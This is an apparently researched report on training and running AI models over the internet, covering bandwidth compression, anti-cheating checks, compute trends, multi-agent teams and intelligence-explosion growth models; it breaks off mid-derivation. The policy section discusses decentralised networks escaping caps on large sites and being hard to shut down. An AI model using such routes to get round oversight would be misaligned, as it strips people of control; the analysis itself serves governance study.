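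The drawback is that results have to cross the internet for every piece of every batch. Pluralis reduced this traffic by making each layer's output vary along a limited number of directions. A machine then sends only the position along those directions, which can be up to 100 times less data. Macrocosmos used a similar method for Orion-100B and cut each message from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. At 60 megabits a second, a message then takes 0.3 seconds to send instead of 19.

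Orion-100B ran at about 65% of the speed the same chips would have reached side by side. But its 48 chips were in five US data centres, with a median upload speed of 856 megabits a second, 14 times the typical home speed. A 2026 Pluralis run that included consumer machines did worse. Its chips achieved 20.5% of their peak speed, according to Pluralis's public dashboard, compared with 40% for a conventional server.

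### Machines that leave and participants who cheat

A data centre's operator knows which machines it has, but an open network has to handle machines that disconnect in the middle of a calculation and owners who try to claim payment for work they have not done.

The usual solution to the first problem is to have spares. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* explains that several devices in the Pluralis system hold each group of layers, so training continues when one leaves. Covenant-72B accepted contributions from at most 20 participants per round, but an average of 24.4 submitted them, so if one dropped out, another could take its place. An average of 16.9 contributions per round passed the checks. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, but too few were present at any one time, and the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule.

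Cheating was a concern for Covenant-72B because anyone could join, and participants earned cryptocurrency through Bittensor, a blockchain network. Each round, a checking program sampled contributions and measured whether each one reduced the model's error on a small batch of text. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. A contribution that helped more with the other data had probably been copied, and it received a negative score. The system also rescaled every contribution to a typical size so that no participant could dominate the average.

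Open networks have broken down despite such precautions. Macrocosmos opened its system to the public in June 2025 with a planned model of 15 billion weights, and the system failed almost immediately because of overload and attacks. The company went back to small experiments for most of a year, and Orion-100B was closed to outsiders. Templar's *checkpoint one*, a progress report from the team behind Covenant-72B, reports failed uploads and an unstable checking program, though it puts the time lost to communication at only 6%.

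The final report on Covenant-72B gives a similar figure. Participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for 70 seconds, over connections limited to 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because each participant had to send about 2 gigabytes, which takes more than two minutes at 110 megabits a second, and then download the contributions of up to 19 others, which takes another ten minutes at 500. The times make more sense if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips. If they had applied to the participant's whole connection, the run would have spent closer to 40% of its time waiting.

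### How large the runs have been

The table compares the main internet runs with Grok 4, the largest known training run. Compute is 6 × weights × tokens, the standard approximation, except for Protocol Models 8B, for which Epoch AI gives only a range covering several runs.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 |
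| Protocol Models 8B (2025) | 8 billion | – | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 | 800 to 8,000 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | 1,000 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 760,000 |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10^21 | 100,000 |

Developers usually announce records by the number of weights, which can be misleading. Orion-100B is the largest model in the table but used the least compute, because Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days to save money. Training it on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, would have taken the same machines seven years. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, in July 2025. But on its website, the company describes that work as a training framework and Covenant-72B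 as a model that people can download. In March 2026 the company said that it had begun retraining its own model in public.

Covenant-72B is also the most capable of the models with published results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and an early version of Consilience scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, scored 65.6% with nearly twice as much training text. Covenant-72B had better data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much slow connections reduced quality. K2, a conventionally trained model of similar size, is a closer match. It beat Covenant-72B on four of the seven tests and lost on three, including MMLU. After both were trained for conversation, K2 scored much higher on school mathematics (79.0% to 63.9%) but lower on following instructions.

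None of these training runs is close to the frontier. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024, and contrasts its roughly 160 chips with the tens or hundreds of thousands used for leading models. Internet training runs are also smaller than the largest open ones. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) reports that the Marin project started training a model on 18 trillion tokens in September 2026, made possible by a foundation's gift of computing time. That run needs about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

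The runs also depended less on spare home computers than their publicity suggests. Covenant-72B and Orion-100B used data-centre chips, and Pluralis itself supplied 92% of the computing power for its 2026 run. The whole network for that run had a peak speed equal to about 29 H100s. Pluralis says an earlier run did use more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips.

### Will internet training catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI compared two trends. The largest internet runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest run of any kind, but their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of 4 each year:

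ln 1,000 / ln 4 ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI itself estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either estimate is reasonable because the runs it counted differed tenfold in size, and parity would arrive between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031. The growth rate is a larger source of error. It comes from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which is 20-fold a year if the increase took 4.4 years and 14-fold a year if it took five. At the lower rate, parity would arrive in 2032.

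The evidence from 2026 does not fit the faster trend. Twentyfold growth from the top of Epoch AI's 2025 range would mean a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, announced in March, is within the 2025 range, and no larger completed run seems to have followed it. The largest run grew eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B about 15 months later, or about fivefold a year. Frontier runs are growing at the same rate, so the gap would never close at that pace. Two runs are a weak basis for a trend, however, and a single large project could return growth to the faster trend.

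BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes one such project, a plan to train a model with a trillion weights on the network that produced Covenant-72B. The network had recently been through a governance crisis. Training would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if the model used all its weights for every token and trained on 20 tokens per weight. At the speed of the Covenant-72B run, that would take nearly 50 years. A mixture-of-experts model would need much less computation, but the network would still have to grow a great deal.

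In a full round, 20 participants processed 236 million tokens in just over 21 minutes, an estimated 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Epoch AI had credited the same network with 9 × 10^17, about 300 times less than a leading data centre. With the lower figure, the difference is nearly 4,000-fold.

### How much computing power a network could gather

Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only basic methods of saving bandwidth, and Epoch AI estimates that rounding the numbers to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of them would allow a model 8 times larger, trained with 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with computing could multiply the compute by another 4, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and developers have other methods to try. Epoch AI is less sure that anyone can assemble enough machines, and it looks at three precedents.

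| Precedent | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Relative to Covenant-72B | Relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2 × 10^25 | 44 times | 1/24 |
| AI data centre worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10^27 | 6,000 times | 6 times |
| A tenth of the world's AI chips in late 2025 | 4 × 10^27 | 8,000 times | 8 times |

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, briefly reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second in 2020, more than the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers combined. Long puts the peak at half that speed. Kryś and colleagues note that about 280,000 graphics chips provided nearly all of the project's computing power, and they warn against applying the total directly to AI. Protein simulations split into separate jobs, whereas the machines in a training run have to keep exchanging results. The figure in the table also assumes that every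 operation is useful, and at 30% efficiency it would fall to 6 × 10^24. In raw speed, the project matched about 2,500 H100s, and Colossus 2 is some 600 times larger.

Bitcoin is the better precedent for how much people will invest in a decentralised network when they are paid. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre of about a gigawatt. The machines are no use for training, since they are built for a single calculation that involves no floating-point arithmetic, so the comparison shows only that a decentralised network can attract that much investment. Bitcoin pays miners in an asset that people already want, whereas people will invest in a training network only if they believe its future models will be worth something.

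The third precedent is idle hardware. At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. If, for illustration, a tenth of the total were idle and joined one network, the network would match Colossus 2. The compute in the table assumes 30% efficiency. Epoch AI thinks a project could reach only a fraction of this stock. Owners can usually rent their chips to someone else.

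From the first two precedents, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could grow by a further 50 to 5,000 times, and that their rapid growth could continue for three to six years. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because at 20-fold growth a year, runs would grow 50 times in 1.3 years and 5,000 times in 2.8. In the 5,000-fold case, internet runs would reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2028, when the frontier, growing fivefold a year, would be at about 5 × 10^28. Even with a network as valuable as Bitcoin's, internet runs would then be 16 times smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for training in 10,000 groups would widen that gap.

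### The developers' case

Long is much more optimistic. He notes that Bitcoin used an average of about 17 gigawatts of electricity in 2022, about 70 times what the H100s Meta planned to buy in 2024 would have used. If payments can draw that much power into one network, he argues, internet training can eventually assemble far more compute than any company and so produce the best models. Cost would then matter little, because users would choose the best model and their fees would cover it. Small networks could start with useful specialised models and grow from there.

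He also expects some savings, because scattered machines need no dedicated cooling, which he estimates at about 40% of a data centre's operating costs, and can use cheap electricity in places too small for a large site. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) makes the same argument and also claims that the runs of 2026 have answered every major objection about feasibility, cost and scale.

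The power comparison is out of date. Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts were about 70 times Meta's figure but are only about 17 times the power of Colossus 2, and companies are planning campuses of several gigawatts. Electricity also costs less than the equipment. At the prices in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, 17 gigawatts of AI data centres would cost around $400 billion. This is why Epoch AI, which measures the value of the equipment, gets such a different answer from Long.

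Cruz claims that training over the internet is already becoming economical. One copy of Orion-100B ran on 16 older chips for $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a participant in Covenant-72B, and an individual could join for $1.25. Joining was cheaper, but training was not, since both projects got roughly 3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.7 billion. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the main companies in the field had raised $145 million between them, less than a tenth of that cost. Some of those companies had hoped to match o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by the end of that year.

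Money could still arrive quickly, as it did for Bitcoin, and cheaper chips that can join and leave freely might lower the cost. But most announced projects remain small. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) reports that one of the training runs presented at a Bittensor conference in September 2026 produced a model with 8 billion weights for $6,500.

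### If the law limited large sites

As long as large companies are free to grow, training over the internet has almost no effect on when advanced AI arrives, because it lags behind the most advanced models, which others train. A legal limit on training at large sites would change that, and by late 2026 such a limit had become a practical question. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for the industry to pace its progress and set out what legislation should contain. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said he hoped developers could agree on common limits.

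Suppose a law froze large sites at the size of Grok 4's training run but exempted internet networks. The table shows how long those networks would take to catch up from the size of Covenant-72B, including the sixfold penalty for training in many groups. Under a cap, large sites could keep training with better algorithms, so the networks would have to match their compute. Under a complete pause, the best existing model would not improve, so better algorithms would help the networks match it with less compute. The second column assumes that algorithms continue to triple the value of compute each year.

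| Growth of internet runs | Cap on compute at large sites | Complete pause at large sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold a year | 2.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 5-fold a year | 5.4 years | 3.2 years |
| Growth ends at the size of Folding@home | Never | 4.5 years |

A pause of a year or two would therefore end before internet training had produced anything better than the models already in use. During a longer pause, internet runs would begin to affect how fast AI advances. These time estimates could be too short, because the companies a pause would stop do much of the research on algorithms, and Google and Meta have done a good deal of the work on low-communication training. The estimates could be too long if a pause made chips cheaper or drew investors towards the networks. A law could also cover any run above a certain size, wherever its machines were, and the networks' growth would then depend on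 how well governments could enforce it.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for policy. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for overseeing AI rely on internet training staying far behind. Kryś and colleagues worry that a network with no central operator would be difficult to shut down, and that powerful models would spread more widely. They also see benefits, such as training on private data that never leaves its owner and power being less concentrated in a few companies. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because those companies can adopt any methods the networks' developers invent. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that fears of losing oversight were overstated, because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train frontier models, even across many locations. Transformer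 adds that a shift towards reinforcement learning could weaken that argument.

Algorithms could also keep improving under a limit on compute. OpenAI has proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text, instead of by the compute they used. In a personal comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, welcomed the idea, arguing that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If better algorithms kept tripling effective compute each year, sites under a fixed cap would have 27 times as much after three years, even without pooling machines over the internet.

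## Running many copies of a model

A network too slow to train a model may still be fast enough to run one. Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so any site with room for a copy can run it independently, and sites need to exchange only text. A 10,000-token answer takes up about 40 kilobytes, at roughly four characters per token, while one set of gradients for a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes, about 1.6 million times as much.

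Developers run many copies of a model during training to produce the attempts it learns from, so copies affect when advanced AI arrives. They also affect takeoff, because they would carry out automated research.

### Reinforcement learning with late weights

In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks that a program can score. The cycle has four stages:

1. Copies of the model attempt a batch of tasks. Each attempt is a rollout.
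2. A program scores the rollouts, for example by checking a final answer or running some code.
3. A trainer adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what scored well and less likely to write what scored badly.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the copies.

If every stage waits for the one before it, most of the machines are idle most of the time. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the copies keep generating rollouts with old weights while the trainer prepares new ones, so the rollouts come from a model that is a few steps out of date.

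Old weights do less harm here than in ordinary training, because the trainer computes every gradient with the current weights and only the examples are old. A correct solution to a maths problem is still correct if an earlier version of the model wrote it. But the current model might have written something else, and the two versions' outputs differ more as the delay grows.

The largest test over the internet as of December 2025 was INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights from the company Prime Intellect. More than 800 machines generated its rollouts, according to Epoch AI. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that training started from an existing reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and used 285,000 maths and programming problems. In each step, contributors' machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and a central cluster used them for eight updates. Relay servers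 then sent the new weights back to the contributors.

Sending the weights took 14 minutes on average. In one of the two main runs, contributors then needed about 22 minutes to supply enough checked answers, and the cluster needed another 22 to train on them. A step would take 58 minutes if these stages ran one after another. Overlapping them could cut that to as little as 22 minutes, but the answers then came from a version of the model at least two steps, or 16 updates, out of date. Overlapping would slow learning overall only if the model learned less than 40% as much per step as it would from fresh answers.

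The evidence suggests the loss is much smaller, at least for short delays. In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, Jaghouar and colleagues found that scores rose as quickly with rollouts up to four steps old as with fresh ones. But that model was about 20 times smaller than INTELLECT-2 and worked with texts of at most 2,048 tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues did not train INTELLECT-2 without delay for comparison.

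The main run provides better evidence about the logistics than about how well the model learns. INTELLECT-2 beat QwQ-32B by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points on four tests of maths, science and programming, but did 1.9 points worse at following instructions. QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The team's larger models also became unstable during training. Jaghouar and colleagues traced much of the problem to a gap in the rule that limits the size of each update, but they had no run with fresh rollouts for comparison, so they could not rule out that the delay made the instability worse.

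Developers also use delayed rollouts when their machines are close together. Prime Intellect later trained a larger model, INTELLECT-3, this way on centralised machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 4 as an earlier example. Epoch AI says rollouts are often two to five steps old. Developers accept the delay because it keeps expensive chips busy, which suggests they lose less from the delay than they would from idle chips.

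Larger models would make the delay longer on slow connections. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. At INTELLECT-2's average speed of 590 megabits a second, sending it would take 7.5 hours, or about 20 of that run's steps, which is far longer than the delays in the preliminary test. Over the 111-terabit-a-second link that DriveNets announced, it would take about 0.14 seconds. Asynchronous learning therefore removes nearly all the slowdown from distance for a company with its own fibre, but a volunteer network with a very large model would still need to compress the data it sends.

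### How much of a training run can spread out

In INTELLECT-2, rollouts took 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training, or about 80% of the total. A simple count of the arithmetic would suggest the opposite, because generating a token takes one forward pass through the model, while training on it also takes a backward pass, which takes twice as much compute as the forward pass.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why rollouts dominate anyway. Chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so they need more hours for the same amount of arithmetic. INTELLECT-2 also discarded any group of answers that all received the same score, because equal scores provide no training signal.

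Discarding groups becomes expensive when tasks are hard. If a model solves a problem with probability *q*, and each answer is simply right or wrong, the chance that a group of 16 is useful is

1 − *q*^16 − (1 − *q*)^16

At a 10% success rate, 81% of groups are useful. At 1%, only 15% are useful, so the developer has to generate nearly seven groups for each one it trains on. At 0.1%, it has to generate about 63. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the share of compute spent on rollouts to grow as models attempt harder problems. But the leading companies publish little about how they divide their compute, and the 80% figure comes from a project that deliberately favoured rollouts because they were easy to distribute.

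If rollouts took a high share of training compute, the power supply of a single campus would limit training less. Suppose that training updates take a fifth of the compute, power use is proportional to compute, and a developer's largest campus has 1 gigawatt. That campus could handle the updates for a 5-gigawatt run, and the developer could generate the rollouts wherever it had spare power. If the developer had no other way to exceed 1 gigawatt, and better algorithms made compute three times as effective each year, the fivefold increase would equal almost a year and a half of algorithmic progress.

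The real gain would usually be smaller, because initial training on text doesn't benefit and large companies can already join campuses with fibre. Asynchronous learning adds the option of using extra sites that are small, far away and cheaply connected.

### One chain of thought has a speed limit

More machines can generate more rollouts, but they cannot make one long rollout finish proportionally sooner. A language model needs each token before it can work out the next. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, estimates the resulting speed for a model with 100 layers. Each token requires at least 200 matrix multiplications in sequence, and each multiplication takes about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently:

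200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second

The chips can process many other requests during those 20 milliseconds. Twice as many machines can therefore produce twice as many answers, each at the same speed as before.

This limit applies to writing text but not to reading it, and INTELLECT-2 used that difference to check that contributors had really run the model. Each contributor's machine sent a compact record of the model's internal state for every 32 tokens. The checker already had the finished text and could process all its tokens at once, so checking the text was up to 100 times faster than writing it.

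A project that needs 10 million tokens of reasoning would take a single copy 56 hours at 50 tokens a second. The table shows how long several copies would take, depending on how many of the tokens must be generated one after another.

| Share of tokens in one chain | 1 copy | 16 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1% | 56 hours | 4 hours | 37 minutes |
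| 10% | 56 hours | 8.7 hours | 5.6 hours |
| All | 56 hours | 56 hours | 56 hours |

These times assume that coordinating the copies adds no time. Even so, when a tenth of the work is sequential, going from 16 copies to 1,000 saves only about three hours.

A developer can make a model run faster by dividing each multiplication among more chips. If a multiplication and the exchange that follows take 9 microseconds, the figure Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used for training, the model can produce about 560 tokens a second, which would cut the 5.6 hours in the table to half an hour. But the chips would spend much of their time waiting for each other, so the same hardware would support fewer copies. This is one reason a developer has to choose between a few fast AI researchers and many slower ones.

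A commenter on the post proposed an extreme version of the idea, a chip with a separate circuit for every weight, which might run up to a million times faster than the brain. The commenter estimated that a model with 175 billion weights would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. Someone replied that signal delays would slow a machine of that size.

The estimate of 50 tokens a second is for the A100, a chip from 2020, and newer chips and smaller models can be faster. Methods that guess several tokens ahead and check them together also increase speed. But in long projects, writing speed may not matter most. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which 16 agents (copies of a model that work through a task using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment) wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks. If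 all 16 ran throughout, each averaged about 7 tokens a second.

At 50 tokens a second, they would have needed only 2 of the 14 days to write everything. They would have spent the other 12 reading, running tests and waiting. Generating text instantly would then have made the project only about 17% faster, so a forecast that assumes AI researchers work as fast as they write could greatly overestimate how quickly they make progress.

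### Dividing a fixed budget among agents

Agents that work together on a task also lose time to coordination. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured this overhead by giving teams and single agents the same total budget. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each team member had only part of the budget, so the experiment shows whether dividing the work wastes compute, but not how much time a team saves.

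In the independent teams, agents worked without communicating, and a program simply joined their results. In the centrally coordinated teams, a lead agent divided the task, checked the parts and combined them. The table gives each team's success rate relative to a single agent's.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent agents | Central coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
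| Web browsing | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Averaged over all tasks and team types, the effect was close to zero (−0.3%). Teams whose members discussed the problem as equals did slightly better than single agents at web browsing (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Small differences in the table mean little, particularly for software and command-line tasks, where each configuration attempted only 20 problems.

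Transcripts suggest why the finance and planning results differed so much. To analyse a company, one agent could study news and regulation, another its official filings and a third its operations, and the lead agent could combine their findings. A single agent had to study these topics one after another and ran out of budget before it got far with any of them. In the Minecraft planning task, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the item in three moves. The teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages between agents used up tokens that the team needed for reasoning.

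Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a task divides into independent parts. This is plausible, but they had no measure of divisibility that could have predicted the result. They scored tasks on how sequential and difficult they are, and finance (0.41) and planning (0.42) received almost the same score.

They also propose a rule that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve and coordination still takes as much work. This could also explain the contrast between finance and planning, since single agents were much better at planning. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the two sets of tasks where agents fixed software or used the command line. But on average, teams of equals did better than single agents at office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, and centrally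 coordinated teams did worse than single agents at command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded 34% of the time.

The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. It rests on an estimate of how the effect of adding agents changes with a single agent's success rate, and that estimate was no longer significant under their stricter tests. The estimate they describe as robust is a different one, which shows that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents. Their 20-term formula explained 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, while a version based only on the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%.

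Central checking helped contain mistakes. The paper estimates that errors were amplified 17 times in independent teams but only 4 times in centrally coordinated ones. These figures measure extra work caused by coordination failures, not wrong answers. Overall, the teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Adding agents helped only up to a point. When Kim and colleagues varied team size up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five under central coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, however, and tokens per agent does not measure speed or quality, so eight may not be the most productive size.

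### Spending more to finish sooner

Companies that use teams of agents usually let them use more computation than a single agent would. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans online research and sends several subagents to search at the same time. On the company's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

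Much of the improvement probably came from the extra computation. In Anthropic's experience, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly 4 times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. When Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed on a related test, central coordination brought almost no gain. The two experiments used different models and questions, so they don't show exactly how much of Anthropic's improvement came from teamwork.

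Running three to five subagents in parallel, each using several tools at once, also cut the time needed to answer complex questions by up to 90%. A developer might therefore get an answer in as little as a tenth of the time, using about four times as many tokens.

Whether using a team of agents is worthwhile during a takeoff depends on what the laboratory is short of. If the next experiment depends on one answer and chips are available, the laboratory should use a team. If it has thousands of unrelated questions and every chip is busy, teams would answer only about a quarter as many questions as single agents with the same number of tokens. Teams would then be worthwhile only for questions that single agents cannot answer.

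Some of the waste came from poor coordination and may shrink. Early versions of the system sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave vague instructions to research a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Clearer instructions reduced such mistakes, but the lead agent still had to wait for the slowest subagent before continuing. Anthropic also considered most programming less suitable for teams of agents than research, because fewer of its parts can be done independently.

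### Finding separate work for every agent

Two large programming projects in 2026 showed that engineers can sometimes make a task easier to divide. In Carlini's experiment, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, software that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. With no lead agent, each copy chose its own problem and created a file to mark it as taken. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three types of processor.

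At first the work was easy to divide. The compiler had to pass hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, the agents moved on to making it work with different small programs.

Sixteen agents then tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Because this was one huge task, every agent ran into the same bug. Each wrote its own fix and overwrote the others' changes, so together they progressed no faster than one agent.

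Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established C compiler, for comparison. A test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the agents' compiler, and further tests could narrow it down. This let different agents find and fix different bugs at the same time. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the agents' compiler, so the agents also had to test pairs of files.

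This method depended on already having a program that did what the agents were trying to do. The agents' compiler was also incomplete, and GCC still had to handle one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. New features often broke old ones, and the programs the compiler produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, judged the result a competent textbook implementation, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Carlini did not repeat the project with only one agent, so the experiment does not measure how much faster 16 agents were.

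The second project began with a complete program, Bun, which is a tool for running and building JavaScript software. Bun had 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, excluding comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into another language, Rust. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 copies of Claude worked for 11 days and wrote more than a million lines, at a cost of roughly $165,000.

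Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year, which would make the agents about 33 times faster. Much of this speed came from running many copies at once. Sixty-four copies working for 11 days amount to 1.9 years of work by one copy. If a single copy could have done the same work with no coordination losses, it would have needed at most 1.9 years, compared with one year for the human team. The year is only an estimate, though, and the 11 days don't include all the preparation and later testing.

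The conditions for dividing the work were unusually good. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and Sumner spent about three hours discussing the approach with Claude before writing any code, according to his account quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Willison (2026) reports that the process included trial runs and adversarial review (deliberate attempts to find faults).

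Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's model. But he says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version of Bun since June 2026, and Willison found evidence of this in his own copy of Claude Code. The agents had therefore produced software that Anthropic was willing to give its customers.

### What these tasks had in common

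Using several agents helped most clearly on tasks with parts they could work on separately, such as company filings, board members or failing tests. It also helped when agents could check each part before the whole worked. The compiler team stopped making progress when it lost that ability and recovered when GCC restored it. Gains were also clearer where a single agent did poorly or would have taken too long. Teams did worst on tasks where each move depended on the last and one agent could already see everything it needed.

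Some AI research is easy to divide among copies of a model. Agents could test a hundred settings for a small model separately, because each test produces its own score. They could also translate old code or search for bugs, much as Carlini's and Sumner's agents did. Interpreting a surprising result and choosing the next experiment are harder to divide, especially if the choice depends on an unfinished training run. Original research also has no equivalent of GCC to show which part of a new idea is wrong.

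The compiler and Bun projects are therefore likely to overstate how well a large population of agents would divide research as a whole.

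## How forecasting models count many researchers working at once

Forecasters rely on a number called the parallelisation exponent, λ, because they cannot simulate thousands of agents dividing up a research programme. Doubling the number of researchers who work at the same time multiplies the rate of progress by 2 to the power λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.7, they make 62% more, and if it is 0, the extra researchers add nothing. Even a drastic change in λ moves the date by only a few years in the best-known forecast of when AI will automate all cognitive work, but in models of what happens once AI does the research, a small change can determine whether progress accelerates at all.

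### The growth equation

In a software intelligence explosion, AI speeds up its own progress by improving algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. Most models of this use an equation from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to the case where AI does all the research:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ

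*A* is the quality of the software, which can mean how much work a fixed set of chips can do. The left-hand side is how fast *A* improves.

The term (*kA*)^λ is the research effort. The number of AI researchers is *kA*, where *A* is software efficiency and *k* depends on how many chips there are. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The exponent λ reduces this number to allow for duplicated work and coordination.

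The term *A*^(1−β) represents how past discoveries affect new ones, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, software would improve by the same percentage every year when β is 0, and by the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage, when β is 1. The constant *c* sets the overall pace.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the two effects that slow progress the "stepping-on-toes effect" and the "fishing-out effect". The stepping-on-toes effect occurs when researchers work at the same time, for instance when two teams test the same idea in the same week. The fishing-out effect would slow even a lone researcher, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

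The equation measures all research effort on a single scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several earlier models that do this, including the 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

### When progress accelerates

Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

g = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

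Each doubling of *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Economists often write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. If *r* is exactly 1, software improves exponentially at a constant rate, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows down.

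When λ is greater than β, the equation gives an infinite *A* on a finite date. To find the date, take the quantity *A*^−(λ−β), which shrinks as software improves. According to the growth equation, it changes at the rate

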